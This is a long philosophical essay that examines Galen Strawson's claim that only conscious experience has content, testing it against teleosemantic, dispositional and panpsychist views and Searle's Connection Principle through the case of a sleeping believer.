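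Others appeal to learning within a single lifetime. Strawson replies in one sentence that the case is "at bottom the same". Yet this suggestion is probably the most important one for Louis, who presumably wasn't born believing that water is wet. Shea describes a child who learns to clap because a parent smiles when the child does it. The clapping acquires the function of making the parent smile, whatever its evolutionary history. Learning might also give functions to the structures underlying Louis's beliefs, and those structures would keep their functions while he slept, just as a gland keeps its function when it isn't secreting anything.

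The remaining suggestion is that a state is about a thing only if it can misrepresent that thing, which seems to exclude the puddle. But Strawson imagines a particle that normally enters a certain state only when it interacts with a particle of another type. One day it enters the state without that interaction, and this sets off a change that shortens its life. He thinks this is already misrepresentation on one view.

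The particle has done something abnormal, but natural selection didn't favour such particles for entering the state at the right time, so it is hard to see what the particle has got wrong. Strawson's other example is better because it involves a reaction that evolved. A tree may react as if certain conditions were present when they aren't, and die as a result. A defender can accept that the tree misrepresents its surroundings, or can set a stricter requirement for representation. Shea also requires that a system produce the same result from a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a plant that closed its flowers only when the temperature changed would fail this test, while one that also responded to light would barely pass.

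Strawson concedes that requiring both the possibility of error and a function connected with survival excludes "about 99.9 recurring per cent" of the candidates. He complains that this still leaves embryos and single cells, and that any further restriction would reflect only our interest in things that seem to act with a purpose. But a defender who is willing to include a few cells doesn't need a further restriction, and including them is far from saying that everything is about something.

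Strawson's deeper complaint is that none of these lines is metaphysically fundamental. That may well be true, but there is probably no fundamental line between living and non-living things either, and we don't conclude that everything is alive or that nothing is. Strawson replies that aboutness is different because each of us knows from conscious thought that it is real and not just a convenient way of talking. That is a good reason to think that conscious thoughts are about things, but it isn't obviously a reason to think that nothing else is.

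### Which link in the chain?

Strawson argues that if Fluke did have states that are about something, they would be about too many things. If A causes B, B causes C and C causes D, then D may carry information about A, B and C. When Fluke detects a pyramid, the causes of its inner state include the pyramid, the light from the pyramid and the signals from Fluke's sensors. Why should the state be about the pyramid rather than the light or the signals?

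Strawson thinks it is silly to suppose that behaviour can settle whether a state has content. He imagines training a robot in an electronic simulator and then moving it to a real room with pyramids in it that matches the simulation. Before the move, the robot's states aren't about the real pyramids. After the move, he says, any sense in which they are about the pyramids is one in which they are equally about the signals reaching its control system.

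The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem that Dretske found in bacteria. Some ocean bacteria that thrive without oxygen contain tiny magnets, which respond to magnetic north and so guide them down to sediment with little oxygen. If someone uses a bar magnet to lead them upwards, they die. Dretske couldn't find anything in the bacteria to settle whether the tiny magnets had misrepresented where the safe sediment is or correctly represented the direction of the local magnetic field. He suggested that a creature represents the more distant thing, such as the sediment, only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, because then no fixed list of nearer causes could replace it as what the creature represents.

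The American philosopher Ruth Millikan instead explains what a signal is about by looking at what uses it. When a frog's visual system signals that something is in front of it, the frog's tongue shoots out. This mechanism survived because it fed frogs, which it did only when there was food where the tongue went. Reflected light and patterns on the retina can't feed a frog, so on Millikan's theory the signal is about food.

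Karen Neander, another defender of evolved-function theories, points out that the visual system evolved to respond to light as a means of responding to the things that reflect it, not the other way round. Shea proposes asking which correlation directly explains the frog's success. The signal's correlation with the presence of a fly directly explains how the frog catches flies. Its correlation with a pattern on the retina helps explain the catch only because the pattern correlates with the presence of a fly.

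The same approach works for Strawson's robot. Once it leaves the simulator and runs on energy from real pyramids, its dealings with pyramids help explain why it is still running. Strawson says nothing except experience could single out the pyramid, but he argues this mainly against theories that rely on behaviour.

Philosophers who explain content by evolved functions still disagree about what the frog represents. Millikan says it represents food. Neander says it represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's eyes aren't sensitive to nutritional value. Shea says it represents something fly-like, and thinks there may be no fact about whether this means a biological kind or any nutritious flying object.

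Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, offers a newer explanation of why perception represents distant objects. It revises Neander's theory by appealing to constancy mechanisms, which let us see a tilted plate as round even though its image on the retina is oval. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* (2019) replies that the central part of this solution is a narrower version of Dretske's, and that Schulte gives no argument for narrowing it. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus seems to be that none of the many attempts to deal with indeterminacy is convincing.

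This helps Strawson less than it might seem to. "Food", "a fly" and "something small, dark and moving" are rival descriptions of the same thing in front of the frog. Even if the frog's signal is indeterminate between them, it is still not about the frog's retina or the sun that lit up the fly, so the excess may be small. Strawson can reply that our conscious thoughts are much more determinate than this, but then he needs to explain what makes them so.

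### Lucy and the moose

Strawson's explanation relies on cognitive experience, the conscious character of thinking and understanding, as opposed to sensation and imagery. He asks readers to compare hearing "I'm reading *War and Peace*" with hearing "barath abalori trafalon". Both are experiences of sound, but only the first includes an experience of understanding.

Lucy is thinking about a real moose, Mandy, whom she has seen or read about. As in the Easter Island statue example, Strawson pairs her with someone else, here an awake man called Louis (not the sleeper). A freak brainstorm gives Louis an exactly similar experience, but he isn't thinking about Mandy. This time the two also have the same relevant dispositions, so dispositions can't explain why only Lucy is thinking about Mandy.

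Causes alone don't settle what Lucy's thought is about either, because it has many causes besides Mandy, including light and activity in her optic nerve. Strawson argues that part of what it is like for Lucy to have this experience is that she takes it to be an experience of a particular moose. This "taking" is built into the experience and isn't a second thought about it. If we trace the causes of her thought backwards, the taking determines that we should stop at Mandy.

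On this account, both causes and experience are necessary. Lucy would be like the man with the brainstorm if she lacked the right causes, and like the robot if she lacked the taking, since the robot's states have causes but nothing singles one of them out.

The account must also explain what an experience is about when someone misidentifies what they see. Suppose Lucy sees a rock in the mist and takes it to be Mandy the moose. Taking it to be a moose can't make her experience about the rock, but Strawson says she also takes it to be a physical object over there in the mist, and this is enough to pick out the rock. He thinks only beings with experience can make mistakes. If someone secretly moved us into a perfect simulator, we would be wrong about our surroundings because we would take ourselves to be seeing real things. The robot wouldn't be wrong, because it has never taken anything to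 be real.

But Strawson distinguishes what it is like to think something from the content that makes the thought true or false. A brain in a vat could have exactly the same cognitive experience as you have when you think that the moon is 238,888 miles from the earth on average, and he says that this experience, considered apart from its causes, is no more capable of being true or false than a sensation is. It is therefore unclear how the taking could select Mandy and not the light from her fur. If the taking already means "this moose and not the light", it seems to have the kind of content that Strawson wants to explain, but if it doesn't yet mean anything, it is hard to see why it should fit the moose better than the light.

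### Is this magic?

Strawson imagines a critic who makes a similar complaint. The critic says Strawson is simply asserting that when experience arrives, "pff!, there's intentionality". Strawson accepts the description and says he holds "the pff! thesis".

Strawson compares it to suddenly seeing what a puzzle picture depicts. He also imagines a man in a daze who sees only an array of colours and doesn't take it to be a scene in the real world. He says that the man's experience has no intentionality at all until he comes to and sees buildings and leaves.

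Most of us recognise this kind of change. But when the man comes to, he can presumably also name what he sees, walk round it and remember it later. A philosopher who thinks content depends on such abilities would therefore expect a difference in content too.

The example also shows that Strawson's view had changed. In the 2002 draft, he says that a baby in the womb has intentionality as soon as it hears sounds, even if it has no sense that its experience is of anything. He mentions that one could adopt a stricter requirement, but he doesn't. By 2005 he has adopted one, since the man in the daze sees colours but has no intentionality. The change makes sense, because a subject singles out one of an experience's causes by taking the experience to be of something, which the baby doesn't do.

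When the critic asks how the quality of an experience can make a thought be about one definite thing, Strawson answers that "it just can". He thinks cognitive experience is a natural phenomenon, like vision and pain, and that there is nothing further to explain. If God could look into his mind and also knew the causes of his experience, God would know that he was thinking about a tree rather than light waves.

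Every explanation stops somewhere, and it may be reasonable to stop at something whose existence we can't doubt. But an opponent could also stop at the claim that a state with the right function and history just is about flies. Strawson would have to reply that we know the power of conscious thought from our own case and have no such knowledge of functions. That reply is quite strong if we really do find taking in our experience.

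Other philosophers have used consciousness to explain even finer distinctions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), they argue that no physical fact about our brains or surroundings makes us think about rabbits rather than undetached rabbit parts, since wherever there is one there is the other. They say the difference in what it is like to think each thought makes the content definite. An obvious objection is that this makes content depend on something beyond the physical facts. Strawson can avoid it because he holds that experience is wholly physical. On his view, the physical facts settle what we are thinking about, but only because they include facts about experience.

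### Does cognitive experience exist?

Some philosophers deny that thinking and understanding have any experiential character beyond the images, inner speech and feelings that come with them. If they are right, Strawson has no "taking" to appeal to.

In one argument from *Mental Reality*, Strawson compares a person who speaks only English with a person who speaks only French as they listen to the news in French. Their experiences differ, and he thinks a difference in sensation can't fully explain this. The example leaves open whether the French speaker also has images and feelings that the English speaker lacks.

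An example from Terence Horgan and John Tienson controls better for the sound. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they use the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring", which may be about going to see one's relatives or about relatives who come to stay. You can say it to yourself in the same inner voice both times, yet it seems different when you understand it differently. This is probably the best kind of argument for cognitive experience, since anyone can try it. But critics such as Michael Tye and Briggs Wright, or Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet, think that sensory experience can account for such differences. For example, you might picture a long drive with the first meaning and an uncle on your sofa with the second.

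The best evidence for the critics may be an experiment Robert Wilson did on himself, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He thought that George Bush was president, and images and sounds from one of Bush's speeches on CNN came to mind. After doodling and walking round the room, he had the same thought again but noticed nothing distinctly Bush-like. If he is right, the same thought can occur with quite different experiences. Strawson would reply that a great deal can be part of our experience without being at the centre of our attention. That may be true, but it also makes introspection less reliable as evidence for his own view.

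Preston Lennon (2023) considers aphantasia, a condition in which people have little or no ability to form mental images. If people with aphantasia have conscious thoughts without any images, images can't be what gives those thoughts their conscious character. But some people with aphantasia have inner speech, and a critic could argue that this gives their thoughts their conscious character instead.

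For his account of taking to work, Strawson also needs cognitive experience to differ according to what we are thinking about. A general feeling of understanding would not be enough, because it might accompany every thought we understand and be the same whether we were thinking about a moose or about light waves. Uriah Kriegel's example, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, comes closer to showing the difference Strawson needs. Kriegel imagines a text that reports a faraway war in one language and tells a bedtime story in another, though the words look and sound the same in both. It is hard to believe that readers of the two languages would have the same experience, but it is also hard to believe that they would form the same images, so critics can still attribute the difference to the images.

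### Strawson or Dennett?

Strawson ends the argument about excess by saying that readers must agree either with him that all intentionality involves experience or with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and that "there is no middle ground". On Strawson's reading, Dennett thinks that there is really no such thing as intentionality, and that we talk about what things believe or want because this helps us explain and predict what they do. Strawson rejects Dennett's view, saying he knows that his conscious thoughts are about particular things as certainly as he knows that he exists.

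Strawson's certainty about his own thoughts is a good reason not to treat all intentionality as a convenient fiction. But it leads to his view that only conscious experience has content only if there is no third option, and that requires every theory of intentionality without experience to imply far too much aboutness. The replies from Millikan, Neander and Shea give us reason to doubt that all such theories do.

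Shea defends a position in between. He compares his recharging robot with the firing pin of a rifle. Pulling the trigger moves the pin, which fires the rifle, and we gain nothing by saying that the pin represents anything. But the robot reaches its power source from many starting points and after many disturbances, and if we described only its inner workings, we would miss what these journeys have in common. Shea thinks this pattern is real, and that the robot's states have genuine content, not just content we find it useful to ascribe.

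Strawson might say that Shea's view is just Dennett's, since Dennett also thought that the patterns we use to predict behaviour are real. But for Shea, content depends on a system's components and history, which would be the same even if nobody ever tried to explain what the system did.

It is less clear whether this is the same thing that conscious thoughts have. Angela Mendelovici, who like Strawson explains intentionality through consciousness, thinks that causal relations alone can't produce it. Woodward points out in *Primer, proposal, and paradigm* that her view still allows a kind of representation that consists in causal relations and isn't intentionality. Strawson says that he doesn't disagree "on any actual matter of fact" with people who say that robots have intentional states. He just thinks it is a bad way to describe what robots and people have in common.

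Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin also think that evolved-function theories explain only a poorer relation to the world, not mental content. In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain (2022) reply that this objection requires two things of content. The first is that it can be true or false, which they think these theories can explain. The second is that it is sensitive to how something is described, as when a person believes something of the morning star but not of the evening star. They argue that the theories don't have to explain this sensitivity. A frog's signal may well not need it, but we expect it of human beliefs.

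So the middle ground is easier to defend for frogs than for Louis, because Shea's theory covers neither beliefs nor conscious states. The British philosopher David Papineau does have a theory of belief, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Roughly, the content of a belief is the condition that would guarantee the success of the actions we base on it. If I go to the fridge because I want food, my belief is that there is food in the fridge, since that would make my trip succeed. One problem is that I also rely on beliefs about where the fridge is and whether I can walk to it. Papineau responds by working out the content of whole sets of beliefs and then comparing sets that share a belief. Even then, success depends on conditions such as gravity and oxygen, about which I may have no beliefs. If someone can solve these problems, Louis's belief could be about water all night,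 because what makes an action succeed doesn't depend on whether he is awake.

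## Are all dispositions directed at something?

Some metaphysicians think that every disposition is directed at its own manifestation, and that this is already intentionality. On their view, the solubility of salt is directed at its dissolving in water, even if the salt stays in a dry jar for ever. They would therefore reject Strawson's claim that dispositions have no content, without appealing to evolution, learning or successful action. If they are right, Louis's belief is directed at something all night simply because it is a disposition.

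The debate goes back to C. B. Martin and Karl Pfeifer. Their paper *Intentionality and the non-psychological* (1986) argued that lifeless physical objects have states with the same features that philosophers had used to define intentionality. Martin and Pfeifer saw "a quick road to panpsychism" here, and thought that philosophers needed a better definition. They didn't conclude that such objects have intentionality.

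The British philosopher U. T. Place drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if dispositions satisfy the definition, then intentionality is the mark of dispositions, and the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano was wrong to think that only mental phenomena have it. In *Powers* (2003), George Molnar made directedness the essential feature of powers, his word for dispositions considered as real properties of things.

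### Salt in a dry jar

People can long for El Dorado though there is no such place. Solubility seems similar, because "this salt is soluble in water" doesn't imply that the salt will ever dissolve, or even that there is any water. Place prefers to say that a disposition is directed at an event, such as the salt dissolving. That event hasn't happened yet and may never happen, much as Joe hasn't yet eaten an apple if he still wants to eat one.

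Oderberg (2017), in *Finality revived*, objects that this feature fits neither minds nor dispositions very well. Seeing is directed at something, yet if Fred sees a bird, there must be a bird. Some powers are also certain to manifest. Human beings are mortal, so they will die, and about half of any sample of uranium-238 will decay in 4.5 billion years.

The dry salt also makes it hard to say what directedness is. If it were a relation between the salt and its dissolving, salt in a world without water would have nothing to be related to, and so wouldn't be soluble. Matthew Tugby, whom Oderberg discusses, answers that the relation holds between two abstract universals, solubility and dissolving, which exist even if nothing ever dissolves. Oderberg thinks it is simpler to deny that directedness is a relation. On his view, salt is soluble because of how it is built, just as you would have the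 power of hearing even if there were no sounds.

Stathis Psillos's *The Inherence and Directedness of Powers* treats this as a puzzle about whether the idea of a power is coherent, since a power is supposed to belong to its object whatever else exists. But if Oderberg is right, the salt's directedness belongs to the salt in itself, so Strawson couldn't set it aside as derived, as he does with the aboutness of books.

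Another feature is indeterminacy. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that you can mean to put a book down on a table without meaning to put it in any particular spot, though it has to land in one. Similarly, salt has the power to dissolve in water, not specifically in this glass at noon on Tuesday. Place (1999), in *Vagueness as a mark of dispositional intentionality*, calls this vagueness within a concept rather than at its boundaries.

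Alexander Bird, a critic of physical intentionality, objects that a power with infinitely many definite outcomes isn't the same as a power with one indefinite outcome. Oderberg replies that the salt's power is a power to dissolve in water, not a power for any one of those outcomes or for the whole list of them. Each particular dissolving is one way of dissolving in water.

Oderberg still thinks that thoughts are indeterminate in a way that salt's power to dissolve isn't. Salt can dissolve only if water breaks the bonds between its ions, while sugar dissolves when water separates whole molecules. A full description of each power has to include this chemistry. But Fred can think about how birds fly without thinking about how they reproduce, and a full description of his thought needn't mention reproduction. Louis's belief that water is wet leaves out chemistry in the same way. If Oderberg is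 right, the belief can't leave out chemistry simply because it is a disposition, since salt's power to dissolve is a disposition too.

### Water and H2O

Beliefs are also sensitive to how something is described. Louis may believe that water is wet without believing that H2O is wet, if he has never heard of H2O. Philosophers call belief reports referentially opaque because swapping one name for another name of the same thing can make a true report false. By contrast, if salt dissolves in water, it dissolves in H2O, whatever anyone knows about chemistry.

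Molnar tried to find a physical example. Acid can turn litmus paper red, and red is the colour of post boxes, but he denied it follows that acid can turn the paper the colour of post boxes. Bird answers that acid can turn the paper the colour that post boxes actually are. It has no power to turn the paper whatever colour post boxes happen to be, since it would still turn the paper red if someone painted them all green.

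Martin and Pfeifer give a more complicated example, in which an acid can turn a piece of litmus paper into the only pink object in a certain place. The paper is also the only object there with a certain mass, but it doesn't follow that the acid can turn it into the only object there with that mass. Oderberg points out that it already was before the acid touched it. He compares the example to a puzzle from the medieval philosopher John Buridan, in which you bought raw meat yesterday and ate what you bought, but it doesn't follow that you ate raw meat. In both cases we go wrong if we forget what changed and what stayed the same, and nobody thinks the meat puzzle makes eating a form of intentionality.

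Place agrees that no physical disposition has this feature, but he doesn't think it matters. On his view, reports of belief are opaque because they work like quotations of what the person would say if asked. Suppose Joe is pleased that Victor has returned, and Victor is the Bishop of Sodor and Man. We can't conclude that Joe is pleased that the bishop has returned unless Joe knows who Victor is. But if Joe is a dog, we can, because a dog wouldn't put it either way. (The observation about animals comes from the American philosopher Donald Davidson.)

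This explanation would suit Strawson, since it derives the difference between "water" and "H2O" from what Louis would say on waking. But as Oderberg notes, it is incomplete, because it doesn't explain why people's words reflect how they think of things. Bauer (2022), in *A Defense of Physical Intentionality*, agrees with Place that opacity isn't essential to intentionality, though he thinks it helps us understand powers.

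### Does salt aim at anything?

Many philosophers find it strange to say that salt is directed at anything. Stephen Mumford asks whether a soluble substance strives to dissolve. Bird says that a person acting towards an end has some concept of it and a plan for reaching it, while salt has neither.

Mumford (1999), in *Intentionality and the physical*, argues that the idea of physical intentionality suggests panpsychism and is unnecessary. On his account, calling salt soluble describes one of its properties by what that property does, and implies something about what would happen in certain conditions. He thinks this account explains everything that directedness was supposed to explain, without making salt seem like a mind.

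Molnar has a good reply to the charge of panpsychism. He denies its assumption that only minds can be directed at things. He thought that powers are neither conscious nor representational. He also thought that even some mental states, namely bodily sensations, are directed without representing anything.

Oderberg explains salt's directedness without appealing to striving, concepts or consciousness. He says that a power is limited to a certain range of outcomes, and that the circumstances within that range make no difference to it. Salt dissolves in some liquids, but it doesn't grow leaves or turn into gold in any of them, and it doesn't matter whether the water is in a glass or a bucket. He thinks Aristotle and his medieval followers meant this when they said that everything acts for an end, and that they never supposed salt was trying to do anything.

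It is hard to deny that salt is directed in this sense, and Strawson has no reason to. He already accepts that Louis is disposed to think that water is wet rather than that water is dry. If directedness is only a limit on what a thing would do, Louis can have it while asleep without anything in him representing water.

Another of Oderberg's objections is close to Strawson's own view. When Fred watches birds through his binoculars, his thought about them is something he is actually doing, whereas a power is only a capacity to do something. So we shouldn't expect a power to have the marks of an actual thought. Oderberg allows that some mental states are dispositions, but says it would be arbitrary for his opponents to consider only those. That is fair in a debate about minds in general, but it doesn't settle the matter for standing beliefs, which may well be dispositions and which most people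 think are about things.

Place avoids the objection by claiming that all mental states are dispositional and that sudden mental events are the beginnings of dispositional states. If that were true, Strawson would be wrong to contrast dispositions with conscious thoughts. But Place gives little argument for this claim, and Fred's thought does seem to be going on now, even if it also disposes him to do things.

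### Grass, or a thought about grass?

Place holds that every disposition is directed at its manifestation. On Strawson's account, Louis's belief that grass is green is a disposition to think consciously that grass is green. If Place is right, the belief would be directed at a future thought rather than at grass.

Even if the disposition were directed at the thought, that would not make the belief true or false, because the belief's truth does not depend on whether the disposition manifests itself. Suppose Louis believes that the bakery opens at eight. If a friend asks him and he thinks "it opens at eight", the disposition has manifested itself perfectly, but the belief may be false, because the bakery may have changed its hours. If nobody ever asks and he never thinks about it again, the disposition never manifests itself, but the belief is still true if the bakery opens at eight.

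If the belief is also a disposition to walk to the bakery at eight, then it is directed at a walk as well as a thought. But adding manifestations doesn't make a disposition true or false, just as salt's solubility isn't true if the salt dissolves or false if it doesn't.

This gap is easy to miss in Place's examples because his standard mental state is a want. He compares "Joe wants to eat an apple" with "the pane of glass is liable to break", and each mentions an event that hasn't happened and may never happen. But Louis's belief that grass is green doesn't involve the future event that Place's account requires, because grass is already green. Even the comparison with wanting is imperfect. If Joe never gets an apple, his want goes unsatisfied, but we wouldn't normally call an unbroken window unsatisfied.

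One feature on Martin and Pfeifer's list is closer to belief. We can say truly that someone hopes that it will rain even if the clause "it will rain" is false. To apply this to the window, Place has to write "it is liable to be true that the pane of glass breaks", which he admits we would not naturally say. He then drops this feature from his account. His reasons have nothing to do with belief. The main one is that the feature doesn't cover knowledge, since people can know only what is true. But without it, his definition of intentionality no longer mentions anything that can be true or false.

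A defender might look for a richer kind of directedness. Place himself notes that the dispositions of living things often involve negative feedback, in which a system detects and corrects departures from its course. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) discusses theories that define goals in this way. On these theories, a falcon is directed at catching its prey because it can reach the prey from many starting points and adjusts its flight if the prey moves. The theories have trouble identifying a goal that isn't reached. If a cat crouches at a mousehole and nothing comes out, its behaviour fits the goal of catching a bird as well as the goal of catching a mouse. The obvious solution is to appeal to what the cat would have done if a mouse had appeared, but Tugby thinks that simple versions of this either face counterexamples or become empty. He considers whether goal-directedness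 might itself be a kind of power.

Goals bring us closer to belief because a system with a goal can fail, but it can fail without being wrong about anything. A falcon may miss a pigeon because it misjudged where the pigeon was, or because a gust of wind blew it off course. Only in the first case has the falcon got anything wrong. To explain the difference, we need something in the falcon that represents the pigeon's position, and theories like Shea's are attempts to explain what that takes. If such a theory works for Louis, his belief has content because of its history and its role in what he does, not merely because it is a disposition.

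Molnar's view is therefore compatible with Strawson's, except in how they use the word "intentionality". Molnar says that powers are directed without representing anything, and Strawson says that nothing in the sleeping Louis represents water. Bauer goes further and argues that powers do represent their manifestations. But even if they do, a fragile glass would represent a breaking, and Louis's belief would represent one of his own future thoughts. That would be the wrong content for his belief that grass is green, which is about grass and not about his thoughts.

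### Is the disposition just the brain structure?

Strawson's other work may be a bigger problem for his argument. In *The identity of the categorical and the dispositional*, Strawson (2008) argues that a thing's dispositions and its categorical properties, such as its structure, are the same thing, although we can think of them separately. He compares them to having three sides and having three angles, which are different concepts even though no triangle could have one without the other.

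The argument is roughly this:

1. Nothing could have all the categorical properties it has without having all the dispositions it has, or the other way round.
2. If two things can't possibly exist apart, the best explanation is that they are one thing.
3. So a thing's whole categorical being is identical to its whole dispositional being.

One objection to the first step is that things with different structures can do the same job, as when two differently built calculators give the same answers. Strawson replies that the calculators still differ in other dispositions, such as how they melt, float or smell. Any difference in structure brings some difference in what they would do. Strawson says that he only has to get you into a room with all your categorical properties to get you there with all your dispositions.

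The second step is more doubtful. Oderberg rejected the conclusion in his reply, *The non-identity of the categorical and the dispositional*. In *Finality revived*, he accepts that material things can't have structure without powers or powers without structure, but says that two effects of one cause can always occur together without being the same effect. He also points out that a square object needs nothing to trigger its squareness, whereas salt needs water to dissolve. Strawson would say that these are only two ways of describing the object, and he challenges his critics to explain why structure and powers can never exist without each other if they aren't identical.

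Strawson writes that "all being is categorical being". If he is right, Louis's dispositions are nothing over and above what is actually there, so Strawson can't rule out content in Louis's neurons just by calling the belief a disposition. He then faces the same difficulty as anyone who agrees with Alston that a belief and the brain structure underlying it are one state.

Strawson could answer that his thesis is about everything that is true of a thing, taken together. This doesn't imply that each disposition is identical to its own piece of structure. The two calculators share the disposition to give 4 when someone enters 2 + 2 but have different circuits, and two people could believe that water is wet with different arrangements of neurons. Paterson (2021) thinks that arguments about this kind of identity may apply to belief and desire, because we naturally describe both as dispositions.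 But even if Louis's belief is identical to some structure in his brain, it has content only if the structure does, and Strawson denies that the structure has content.

So the two views are consistent, but the identity thesis weakens his separate argument about dispositions. A conscious thought has effects, and so it has powers. If the thesis holds for conscious thoughts as well as for tables, then the whole being of a thought is dispositional as well as categorical. When Strawson calls experience "essentially non-dispositional", he presumably means that an experience is always going on and is never just something that would happen. He can't mean that experience and dispositions belong to different parts of reality. His presumed meaning is plausible, but then Louis lacks an experience at midnight, and the fact that his belief is a disposition is no further reason to deny that it has content.

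### Experience in the particles

But Strawson's panpsychism makes it less clear that a sleeping brain lacks experience. In *Realistic Monism*, Strawson (2006) argues that anyone who believes that everything is physical should accept something like panpsychism, the view that every real concrete thing involves experience. He reasons that experience is certainly real, so if everything is physical, experience is physical too. He concludes that there must be more to neurons than physics and neuroscience can describe.

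Strawson next borrows an idea from the physicist Arthur Eddington. We learn from physics how matter affects our instruments, but not what matter is like in itself. The exception is our brains, where we know from the inside that some of what goes on is experience. Eddington thought it silly to assume that the rest of matter has a nature incompatible with thought and then wonder where thought comes from. Eddington's point shows at most that the rest of matter could involve experience. To conclude that it does, Strawson also relies on the claim that experience couldn't arise from ingredients wholly without it.

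Combined with the identity thesis, this seems to imply that there is experience in Louis even while he sleeps. His dispositions are nothing over and above the actual being of his brain, which involves experience. So even if only experience has content, the content of his belief might still be present while he sleeps.

Strawson answered in the 2002 draft that any content in the particles isn't the content of Louis's beliefs. He could add that an experience in the parts of a thing needn't be an experience of the whole. If everyone in a stadium has a headache, it doesn't follow that the crowd has a headache of its own. Similarly, Louis may be having no experience even if every particle in his brain is having one.

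Strawson's 2005 account gives him a further answer. On that account, an experience is about something only if the subject takes it to be of something, and the man in the daze doesn't. An electron's experience, if it has any, is presumably much simpler than that man's. So there could be experience throughout the sleeping brain without any of it being about water or anything else. Panpsychism also doesn't commit Strawson to the view that aboutness is everywhere, a consequence he had objected to in his opponents' position.

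Still, Strawson can no longer say that there is no experience in the sleeping brain, only that there is none of the right kind. He also has to say that when Louis wakes and thinks about water, the tiny experiences in his brain somehow combine into one experience in which he takes something to be water. Nobody has a good account of how this happens. But that is as much a problem for Strawson's view of Louis awake as for his view of Louis asleep, and it gives us no reason to think that Louis's belief has content while he sleeps.

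## Can a disposition take its content from the conscious states it produces?

Many philosophers who agree with Strawson that consciousness is the source of all content still think that Louis is in a state about water while he sleeps. On their view, his belief takes its content from the conscious thoughts it would produce and has none of its own. Similarly, a shopping list in a drawer is about milk because of the person who wrote it, although paper and ink have no experience.

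The shopping list shows that something can have derived content while everyone is asleep. But the writer thought about milk before making the list, whereas Louis's belief would have to take its content from thoughts that come later, or that never come if he dies in the night.

### Where the defenders of consciousness disagree

The phenomenal intentionality theory is the view that all intentionality either is the intentionality of conscious experience or derives from it. According to the May 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the theory, most of its defenders allow for derived intentionality. Relatively few hold the stronger view that only conscious states are intentional, partly because it is hard to see how a belief like Louis's could consist of experience.

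A defender of the theory can say three things about Louis's belief:

- It has no content. Strawson, David Pitt and Angela Mendelovici say this, though Mendelovici thinks the belief still represents something in a lesser way.
- It has derived content. John Searle, David Bourget and Uriah Kriegel say this, and they disagree about how the derivation works.
- It has an experience of its own, which Louis doesn't notice.

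In their encyclopedia entry, Bourget and Mendelovici say they know of nobody who takes the third option for standing beliefs. Some philosophers do take it for certain unconscious processes. Sam Coleman argues from three premises: everything mental has content, content is based in the qualities we know from experience, and some of the mind is unconscious. He concludes that qualities which carry content can exist unconsciously. If we applied this to Louis, his brain would contain a separate quality for each of his thousands of beliefs throughout the night. Nothing rules that out, but the only reason to believe it is that it would let us keep all three premises. Strawson would give up the third premise before he accepted that conclusion.

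In *Being an Experience as the Mark of the Mental*, Voltolini (2024) defends a view very close to Strawson's 1994 position and accepts that it implies standing beliefs are not mental. He calls this the most problematic consequence of his view, but tries to show that it is less serious than it seems.

Schiller, in *Phenomenal Dispositions*, thinks that the no-content view is untenable for anyone who bases content on consciousness. To tell their conscious thoughts apart, people must have beliefs about what each thought represents, so beliefs help to explain how they sort their thoughts. Strawson has an answer, since he agrees that people have these beliefs and denies only that the beliefs have content while no one is thinking them.

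### Searle's Connection Principle

The best-known argument for derived content is in Searle's *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). Searle concludes that every unconscious intentional state is potentially conscious. He calls this the Connection Principle.

He starts from the sensitivity of beliefs to how a thing is described. Someone can believe that the evening star is beautiful without believing it of the morning star, though both are Venus. Searle calls the way a state presents its object its "aspectual shape". Kriegel (2003), in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, reconstructs the argument more or less as follows:

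1. Unconscious beliefs really are about things.
2. A state that is really about a thing presents it under some aspect.
3. So an unconscious belief presents its object under some aspect.
4. An unconscious belief consists of nothing but a state of the brain, and no fact about neurons makes them present Venus as the evening star and not as the morning star.
5. So the belief must get its aspect from something else.
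6. The only thing it could get its aspect from is how it would present Venus if it were conscious.
7. So the belief could be conscious.

Searle defends the first step by pointing out that we use unconscious beliefs to explain what people do. He thinks these explanations would lose their power if we meant them only as metaphors.

Kriegel describes a way to resist this. When a fish detects a whale and flees, the information in its brain state explains why it flees. But there may be no fact about whether that information concerns a whale or a collection of undetached whale parts, and the fish would flee in the same way from either. So a state may explain behaviour without presenting anything under a definite aspect. If human unconscious beliefs are like this, they carry information, but only conscious states are really about anything. This is very nearly Strawson's position, and one can reach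 it by keeping most of Searle's premises and dropping the first.

Searle could reply that a woman who believes that whales are mammals has a belief about whales, not whale parts, because her conscious thought would be about whales. Kriegel doesn't try to settle the matter. Both views make content depend on consciousness, but they differ over whether a state can inherit an aspect from a conscious thought that its owner isn't having.

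#### Can the brain fix an aspect after all?

Most of the criticism concerns the fourth step. Neurons have histories and connections as well as electrical activity, and the theories of Millikan, Neander and Shea all use such facts to explain content. According to Kriegel, Searle's best reason for thinking these facts can't supply an aspect is that they are the same for rabbits as for undetached rabbit parts.

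This reason is much better for some aspects than for others. If Louis believes that the evening star is beautiful, he will look west after sunset, and he won't set an alarm for dawn. If he believes that water is wet and has never heard of H2O, his belief will affect what he does with towels but not how he answers a chemistry exam. So a belief's role in a person's life can distinguish the evening star from the morning star, and water from H2O, without consciousness. But it may not distinguish rabbits from rabbit parts. Searle introduces aspects with examples like the evening star and water, but he needs examples like the rabbit to show that the brain can't supply aspects.

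According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Van Gulick objects that Searle's idea of an aspect already includes consciousness. If an aspect is how a thing seems to the subject, then only conscious states have aspects in themselves, but a critic needn't agree that unconscious beliefs have aspects in that sense. If having an aspect only means representing a thing in one way and not another, Searle hasn't shown that only consciousness can provide one. Martin Davies is more conciliatory, suggesting that Searle may be right about one kind of intentionality, while cognitive scientists use other kinds that don't depend on consciousness.

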